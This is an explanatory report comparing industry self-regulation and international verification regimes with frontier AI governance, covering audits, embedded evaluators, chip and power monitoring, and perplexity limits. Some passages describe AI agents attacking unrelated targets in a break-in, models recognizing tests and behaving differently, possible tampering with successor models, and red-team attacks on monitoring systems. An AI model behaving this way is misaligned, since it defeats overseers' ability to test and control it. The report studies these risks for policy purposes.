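Gomez's complaint is harder to satisfy along with Karpf's. Gomez wants more participants, and the obvious candidates include Cohere and other developers that compete with the three companies behind the Standards Authority. Giving them seats would make it harder for those three to write rules that favor themselves, but it would also give the industry more votes, and Karpf thinks it already has too much influence.

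## Do shared rules work in other industries?

Gomez and Karpf both distrust a safety body that the industry controls. Other industries have run such bodies for decades, and governments have agreed on common rules for ozone-destroying chemicals, bank capital and nuclear material. The results of several of these arrangements can be measured.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The code required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but let each company decide by how much. Companies graded their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code,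 but it expelled nobody in the program's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the emissions data that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

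Members polluted more than comparable companies when the program began, and they improved more slowly afterward. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method could estimate the program's effect only from the few companies that joined or left. They were therefore more confident that the program had not helped than that it had done harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only the companies outside the program improved faster after 1990 than before.

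A later study with more years of data found worse results for the program. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for the fact that companies chose whether to join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so members were roughly three and a half years behind similar non-members.

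The program did better on accidents. Estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. One likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, so managers want good advice on preventing one. Toxic emissions mostly harm other people, so a company needs some pressure as well as advice to reduce them.

In 2005 the program began to require that independent outsiders certify its members. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents at 1,460 plants before and after the change and finds no statistically significant effect. The study did not cover pollution, and because accidents are rare, it could have missed a small improvement in safety.

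### Nuclear power: grades, insurers and a regulator

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The head of one utility told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", because a second accident could shut down the whole industry. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed account of INPO, takes its title from that idea.

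The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time, 26 utilities ran 66 nuclear sites. Every 24 months, about 20 inspectors spent two weeks at each site and graded it from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every site's grade. Any executive whose site had earned a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A grade of 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received that grade since the late 1980s.

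*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive from Rees's book who called this "management by embarrassment". The method depends on secrecy. INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, and Rees found that inspectors softened their criticism because executives were nervous about what the reports might expose. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive said this led to franker discussion. The drawback is that the public cannot check the inspectors' work.

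Embarrassment would probably not be enough without two outside forces, one of which is insurance. The industry's mutual insurer sees INPO's grades and charges well-run sites less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would probably lose its coverage. By 2011 no utility had tried. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, adds that federal law made the plants insurers of each other, since all must contribute if one has a very costly accident.

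The other force is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. From 1984 INPO complained repeatedly about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors reported staff asleep on the job, but the owner resisted. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown, and when the owner submitted a restart plan, an industry panel that INPO had assembled condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's criticism had little effect until the plant could not run without the NRC's approval.

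INPO also answers Karpf's question about who would pay the evaluators. Utilities fund it according to how many reactors they own, and it matches industry salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or just under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. It borrows additional inspectors from other utilities. But its board consists mainly of the chief executives whose plants it inspects, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether it can be impartial.

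The nuclear industry's record improved greatly after 1979. Plants ran at less than half of their capacity in the early 1970s and at almost 91 percent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer, and they fell most at the plants that had been the least reliable. But Taylor and Wolak list several possible causes besides INPO. Larger companies bought up plants, and some state regulators and new electricity markets began to reward owners for keeping their plants running. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did in the chemical industry.

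INPO has also failed to prevent serious safety problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the top of the reactor. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island, and noted that the NRC had allowed the plant to delay shutting down for an inspection. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reports that INPO, in a confidential report, blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned of that warning only because someone leaked it to the *New York Times*.

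### Brokers: strong powers and missed frauds

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed AI body, has much more legal power than INPO. It operates under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Between 2004 and 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms a year, banned 433 individuals and collected about $97 million in fines, according to the *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009).

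Yet it missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor heard from at least five credible sources that the financier Allen Stanford might be selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. One was a five-page letter in which the SEC called the returns "too good to be true". Staff in Dallas cut their investigation short because they doubted they had authority over certificates from an offshore bank, and they fined Stanford's firm $10,000 for its advertising. Investors held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in late 2004 and $7.2 billion when the SEC shut the scheme down in 2009.

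Nobody appears to have warned FINRA about Bernard Madoff, whose fraud cost investors an estimated $64 billion. He ran it from a separate floor of his offices and told examiners that his firm had no customer accounts. Bowsher and colleagues, who sat on FINRA's board, found that the regulator's routine examinations relied almost entirely on what firms told examiners. They recommended that examiners check some of that information with banks and auditors.

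Government supervision by the SEC did not make up for these weaknesses. A review for the SEC's inspector general found critical mistakes in nearly every part of the agency's own examinations of Madoff. InvestmentNews' *Ketchum on monitoring Stanford* reported that an SEC office had suspected Stanford since 1997. The SEC was also slow to supervise FINRA properly. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the SEC had no documented way of deciding which of FINRA's shortcomings to follow up (InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*), though by 2024 GAO reported that the SEC had set itself performance goals and was meeting them.

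As in the two-company game, deterrence needs both a real penalty and a good chance of detection. Responsible Care had almost no penalty for breaking its rules, so better inspection could have added little deterrence. FINRA could end a firm's business, but its chance of catching a well-hidden fraud was low.

### The ozone treaty: making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out could have kept using cheap CFCs while everyone else paid to protect the ozone layer. To discourage this, the treaty barred members from buying CFCs from nonmembers and later from selling CFCs to them. Members also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from nonmembers.

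Countries had more to lose by staying out as more of the others joined. Suppose a country saves 3 by continuing to use CFCs, but would lose 10 if it could not trade the restricted goods at all. If its loss from staying out is proportional to the members' share of its market, joining is better once that share is above 30 percent. The first members need some other reason to join, but after that each new member makes others more likely to join.

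Payments lowered the threshold further. In 1990 the members created a fund, financed by rich countries, to cover the extra cost to developing countries of switching to other chemicals. In the example, a payment of 2 would cut the gain from staying out to 1, so the country would join once *s* passed 10 percent. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply.

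Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it bans. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

The treaty was easier to keep than most, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. There was still some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after this became public. Scientists used air-monitoring stations to detect emissions that countries had not reported, but only about six years after the rise began.

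### Bank capital: a minimum that banks learned to get around

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses. Holding more of it makes a bank safer but usually less profitable, so a country that requires more than others puts its own banks at a disadvantage. In the 1980s the US Congress wanted stronger banks, and American banks complained about Japanese competitors that held less capital. The United States and Britain drafted a joint standard, which foreign banks in New York and London might have had to meet. This put pressure on other countries to agree, and in 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the leading economies, agreed on a common minimum.

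The 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital had no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it. Among large banks in the main participating countries, average capital rose from 9.3 percent of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. National regulators were raising their standards anyway, so the accord may not explain the whole increase.

The main rule of the 1988 Basel Accord required banks to hold capital equal to 8 percent of their assets, after weighting them for risk. A $100 million company loan counted in full and required $8 million of capital, whether the company was sound or close to failure. A bank could therefore earn more on the same capital by selling its safest loans and keeping riskier ones. It could also move loans into a separate legal entity and promise to lend that entity money in an emergency. If the promise ran for less than a year, the bank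 needed no capital for it, so banks made promises that lasted 364 days. Many of these entities got into trouble in 2007, and the banks bore the losses.

A revised accord in 2004 tried to fix the crude risk weights by letting large banks calculate their own. If a bank's model cut the weight on $100 million of mortgages from 50 to 15 percent, the capital it needed fell from $4 million to $1.2 million. The British lender Northern Rock won approval to use its own models in June 2007, raised its dividend by 30 percent in July because it appeared to have capital to spare, and needed emergency support in September. When the Basel Committee later gave 32 banks the same hypothetical loans to assess, it found that differences between their models could lower a 10 percent capital ratio to 8 percent or raise it to 12 percent.

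American investment banks had even more freedom. From 2004, the SEC let the largest ones assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed", according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

After the crisis, the Basel Committee raised the minimum capital requirement, added a simple limit on borrowing that ignores risk weights, and limited how far banks could use their own models to reduce the capital they needed. But each government still had to put the rules into law. In 2014 the committee judged the European Union's version materially noncompliant but could not penalize it. American regulators proposed in 2023 to raise the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent, then cut the increase to 9 percent the next year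 after heavy lobbying. More than 30 years after governments first agreed on a common minimum, Britain postponed its final rules to 2027, partly to see what the Americans would do.

### Nuclear safeguards: declared and undeclared sites

The IAEA, the model for some proposed AI inspection agencies, has an unusually precise task. It tries to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material is nearly ready to use in a bomb, the agency aims to detect the loss within a month.

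The IAEA's greatest success in detection came in North Korea. In 1992 the government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA analyzed samples from the site and concluded that North Korea had done so several times. North Korea then refused the agency's request for a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade's warning from the inspectors but failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

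The agency missed several secret programs:

- **Iraq** pursued a bomb during the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. They learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.
- **Iran** built an enrichment plant at Natanz that an exile group exposed in 2002. Inspectors then uncovered much of the program's history.
- **Libya** bought enrichment equipment on the black market and revealed it in 2003, after talks with the United States and Britain.
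- **Syria** was building what the IAEA later judged was very likely a reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007.

All four relied mainly on sites or work they had not declared. After the Iraq case, the IAEA developed a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to undeclared places. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but it is voluntary, and Iran and Syria are not applying it.

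In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Safeguards inspections probably helped by reassuring countries that their neighbors were not building nuclear weapons. Alliances and American pressure also helped, and nobody can say how much of the difference was due to inspections.

### Five conditions for success

| | Outside sanctions | Few participants | Measurable duties | Shared cost of failure | Penalty for staying out |
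| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care, early years | None | No, 130 to 160 firms | No, firms set their own targets | Industry's reputation | Small |
| INPO | NRC can close a plant | Yes, 26 utilities in 2011 | Mostly | Very high | Loss of insurance |
| FINRA | Expulsion, backed by the SEC | No, 4,895 firms in 2008 | Partly | Low | Cannot deal with the public |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade restrictions | Few producers | Yes, tons of chemicals | High | Loss of trade |
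| Basel accords | Only from each bank's own government | Few at first | Yes, but easy to game | High, though governments rescue banks | Some loss of market access |
| Nuclear safeguards | Security Council, subject to vetoes | No, most countries | Yes, for declared material | Partly | Less access to nuclear trade |
| Frontier AI | Strong in Europe, weak in the United States | Few leaders, many followers | Mostly no | Uncertain | Strong in Europe, weak in the United States |

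INPO and the Montreal Protocol did best and met all or nearly all of the conditions, so it is hard to say which condition mattered most. Six cases are also too few for a firm rule, and people remember famous successes better than minor ones. In the Tuck School of Business paper *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly found that effective industry programs drew on pressure from governments or campaigners, had impartial checks, and gave members a place to negotiate new rules.

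Shared rules worked less well where one of these conditions was missing. A chemical company could stay out of Responsible Care and still benefit from the trade association's lobbying, as Nash points out. Brokers had to join FINRA and could lose their business for breaking its rules, but one firm's fraud rarely threatened the others, so rivals had little reason to watch each other. The Basel rules were easy to express as a number, but banks improved that number without becoming safer.

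### How frontier AI scores

Frontier AI's strongest advantage in adopting shared rules is its small number of participants. Six companies signed the White House Accord, far fewer than the 26 utilities that INPO brought together. But new competitors can enter AI more easily than nuclear power, where opening a plant requires a license and years of construction. A new AI developer can learn from published research and build on open-weight models, so a body that covered every leading company today might not do so in two years.

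Whether a company faces outside sanctions, or a penalty for staying out of a shared scheme, depends on where it operates. The European Commission can fine a developer or remove its model from the market. In the United States, no agency backs AI safety standards the way the NRC backs INPO's, and the planned AI standards authority could begin without Meta. Insurers could provide some of the missing pressure, as the nuclear insurer did, but only if they trusted the authority's judgments enough to base premiums on them.

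AI scores lowest on measurable duties. Regulators can measure the computing power used in training, as they can measure tons of CFCs, but that figure is a poor guide to how well a company has controlled a model. They have no comparable measure of whether a model would deceive its developer. Under the White House Accord, as under Responsible Care, each company sets its own standards. Capability thresholds can be gamed, as the Basel risk weights can, because a developer could train a model to do slightly worse on the tests that trigger stricter duties.

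It is harder to judge whether one AI company's failure hurts the others. Taylor and Wolak point out that governments can close every nuclear plant after an accident because electricity companies have other ways to generate power. Governments cannot do the same with banks, and AI is becoming more like banking as businesses come to rely on it. Customers who leave one AI developer can also go to another.

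Suppose a company gains customers worth 8 when a rival has an accident, but loses that gain and another 30 if governments respond with restrictions. If the chance of restrictions is *x*, the company's expected gain is 8(1 − *x*) − 30*x*, or 8 − 38*x*, which is negative only if *x* is above about 21 percent. Below that, the company has little selfish reason to help its rival become safer. After the Hugging Face break-in, California sued only OpenAI, but the accidents of that summer also increased the pressure for rules that would bind everyone.

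### Where the comparison breaks down

When the nuclear industry founded INPO, most utilities had a local monopoly and regulators set their prices, so companies were not racing each other and gained little by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak worried that newer electricity markets were changing this. A nuclear plant spends about $15 to produce a megawatt-hour that normally sells for $50 to $60, but in the summer of 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. At that price a plant earns about 75 times its usual margin, so the owner has a strong reason to postpone a safety shutdown. A frontier AI developer is constantly tempted in a similar way by the chance to get ahead of its rivals.

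Nuclear plants also stay the same for decades. INPO inspects each site every two years, and an inspection takes five or six weeks including preparation and review. If an AI developer produces a new generation of models every four months, it will go through six generations between inspections. In 2010, ExxonMobil's chief executive objected to copying INPO for offshore drilling for a similar reason: drilling companies keep moving to new places and adopting new technology. Oil companies also had to protect trade secrets from inspectors on loan from competitors, a problem that is at least as serious for AI.

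Under the ozone treaty, companies replaced one product with another that did the same job. Minimum safety rules for AI would be comparable if they added only a modest cost. A limit on capability would be a much larger sacrifice, because no substitute offers the same commercial or military advantage. Paying a country to accept such a limit would therefore cost far more than helping it switch to different refrigerators.

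Most of these arrangements also began after something had gone badly wrong. INPO followed a meltdown, and Responsible Care followed thousands of deaths. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol before most of the harm had occurred, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But they could see the damage growing each year and had time to tighten the treaty. They might have neither advantage if an AI system escaped its developer's control.

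## Can compliance be checked?

Rules for AI developers cover many things, from testing a model to protecting its weights, and each kind of rule requires different evidence. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, inspectors could measure a banned chemical in tons.

### What an inspector has to see

A rule might require developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum describes one such test, in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps with and without a model's help, and testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. A signed statement that the test took place is weak evidence of compliance, so an inspector also needs the raw results and has to confirm that the developer tested the model it went on to use and made a real effort to bring out that model's abilities. Even then, the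 results may be misleading, because some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

Someone has to attack safeguards to find out whether they work. METR reported that in early 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Such attacks can prove that a safeguard is weak, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker couldn't beat it in the time available.

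The security of model weights is harder to confirm. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so a company that has never noticed a theft may have failed to detect one. An inspector can check who has access, look for unusually large data transfers and hire people to attempt a theft.

Inspectors can use arithmetic to help check whether a training run stayed within a size limit. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* computing operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model divides text. If a developer declares 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, the run should have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is consistent with using 5,000 chips for 30 days at 10^15 operations a second each, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^25. If the developer had declared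 only half as many tokens, more than half of the chips' work would be unexplained. This check works only for chips that the inspector knows about.

### Published reports and outside audits

A published report gives outsiders the least access, because the company chooses the evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with some non-public material and found the evidence inadequate, because the survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Someone who read only the original report could have missed how little the survey showed. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since.

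Outside auditors see more, but usually for a limited time. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's staff acknowledged that their methods would not have worked against a company trying to game the review. The outside auditors that the White House Accord requires will face the same difficulty.

An auditor can check compliance by examining a random sample of tasks. If a company fails to monitor 2 percent of its AI agents' tasks, an auditor who checks 50 tasks has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one unmonitored task (1 − 0.98^50), and one who checks 200 has a 98 percent chance. Smaller fines can deter violations when detection is more likely. But the sample has to be drawn from a complete list of tasks, and the auditor depends on the company for that list.

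### Evaluators inside the company

Even a good audit can come too late if it only covers the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. While only the company's own staff are using it, a misaligned model might also tamper with its successor. In August 2026, METR's outside investigation of the break-in helped show how the agents had behaved. Amodei cites it when he describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task.

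Embedded evaluators can watch a model's development as well as test the result. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received equipment and workspace from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems roughly as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team can, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture.

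Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR, as a nonprofit, can accept donations. It says on its home page that AI companies have also given it access to their models and tokens for running them. Donations are a partial answer to Karpf's question about who would pay the evaluators, but METR relies on the companies for access, which donors cannot supply.

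Evaluators' personal ties to AI companies are a separate problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties to a client would have to step aside. That standard may be hard to meet in a field with so few experts, but disclosing the ties does not remove them.

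Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions. Anthropic can remove confidential information, though, and it used that right heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

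Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. That may be enough for a rival deciding whether to keep its own safeguards, provided METR also works inside the rival and applies the same standard there. METR is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes those agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

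The evaluators at Anthropic cannot stop a training run or a release. If they found a serious danger, they could warn managers and publish their conclusion, but Anthropic could carry on or withdraw their access. Embedded evaluators could have influence like that of bank supervisors if a law protected their access and required their findings to go to a regulator that could block a model.

### What a secret training run would need

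Evaluators can inspect a project only when invited, and a government hiding a project will not invite them. Rivals would have to find it by looking for its chips, electricity use or staff.

Suppose a government wants to secretly train a model within 100 days using 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. Assume it uses Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, which is about the rate implied by the figures in MIRI's draft treaty. One chip then performs 8.64 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so the project needs about 11,600 chips. If each chip requires 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the site would draw about 16 megawatts. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, the chips would cost about $360 million.

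| Size of run (operations) | H100 chips for 100 days | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 116 | 0.16 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 1,160 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 11,600 | 16 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 116,000 | 160 megawatts |

The number of chips and the power they need depend heavily on the assumptions. If each chip performed only 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the 10^26 run would need 29,000 chips and 41 megawatts. If the government could wait a year, it would need only about 3,200 chips and 4.4 megawatts at the original rate. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, an equally capable model would need about 1,300 chips two years later.

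A government could also divide the chips among several buildings. Training across distant sites is slower and more complicated, but the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model using chips on three continents in 2024.

### Checks between countries

The table compares the main ways of finding such a project. The sizes in the last column are rough estimates based on the example above.

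| Method | Status | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting chips | Partial, through sales records and export licenses | Tens of thousands of smuggled or previously stockpiled chips |
| Satellite images | In use | A site of up to tens of megawatts in an existing factory or underground |
| Power records and heat | In use where data are available | About 16 megawatts within a large factory's normal use, or a site with its own generators |
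| Location reports from chips | Early product | Any number of older or disconnected chips |
| Reports on what chips are computing | Research and prototypes | Any number of chips without the equipment |
| Inspections | No international system for AI | An undeclared site of any size |
| Whistleblowers and spies | In use | A small, loyal team |

A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and the machines that produce them, which makes chips much easier to count. An agreement could give each new chip a record from the factory onward. Existing chips are harder to trace. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That many chips, if they were as fast as H100s, would be enough for 12 projects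 like the one above.

Satellites are best at finding large, purpose-built data centers. Analysts can watch the construction and estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. A site drawing the 160 megawatts needed for a training run of 10^27 operations would be difficult to hide from satellites, but a 16-megawatt site could look like an ordinary industrial one.

Timing a chip's reply to a coded message from a server at a known location can help show where the chip is. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometers of the server. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Such software does not show what the chip is computing, and a government running a secret project would not install it.

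*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined how governments could check rules covering thousands of advanced chips without exposing secrets. It identified six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. It concluded that governments could eventually verify compliance this way, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

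Devices of this kind could let inspectors at a declared site check that a company was running an approved model instead of training a new one. But the inspectors, like nuclear inspectors, would still need other people to find undeclared sites.

The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know about a secret project. Suppose each person on the project has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 people then has a 92 percent chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 people has a 22 percent chance. If AI agents did more of the research, a secret project would need fewer people, so leaks would be a less reliable way to detect it.

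For now, governments are much more likely to detect a huge new data center than a modest project in an old building. Detecting data centers helps more with enforcing a limit on the largest training runs than with checking a minimum safety standard, because safeguards don't require distinctive chips, buildings or power lines.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Even full access to a company would not settle how to measure a limit on capability. A limit on computing power becomes outdated as methods improve, and tests of specific skills become too easy. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

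Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.83, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

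Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 1.04 in this example. OpenAI measures it on its own internal source code (KIberblick, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, 2026). The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
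| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. A company could check its model against the limit as soon as pretraining finished, before further training or release. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also stayed informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

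Pachocki acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies, do not show which abilities a model has, leave out progress after pretraining, and have an unknown lower limit. He did not name anyone to judge compliance. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also named no outside verifier in the essay they published eight days later.

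A neutral body could fix much of the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same secret set of texts. It would also have to adjust for differences in how models split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 90. Their losses per token would be 0.9 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

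### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss would be a poor limit by itself because it covers only pretraining, and models gain many of their abilities in the reinforcement learning that follows.

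Among OpenAI's models, a lower loss does not always mean greater capability. GPT-4o and o3 both have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137, according to a Sina Finance column on Kaplan's figures. A rule that banned any model with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

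Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A model can learn to earn its rewards in ways its developer did not intend.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He analyzed 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of many benchmarks rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a fixed limit would roughly halve the rate of progress. The reduction might be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

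Companies could also game the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

A company could cheat less obviously. Suppose a developer trains a model with a loss of 0.76 to give a probability of one in a million to 1 percent of the test's tokens that it would otherwise have predicted almost perfectly. Each of those tokens adds about 13.8 to the total loss, because ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8. The average loss rises by 0.138 to about 0.90, so a model capable of groundbreaking mathematics would score almost the same as GPT-4.

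Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities. But they would sometimes struggle to decide what counts as cheating. For instance, a developer might have a good reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even if that made its score worse.

Larsen and his colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, provided a reasonable third party enforced it. Their larger worry, which Kaplan also raised, is that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Capabilities could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. Larsen and his colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods, which is much harder to observe than a finished model's score.

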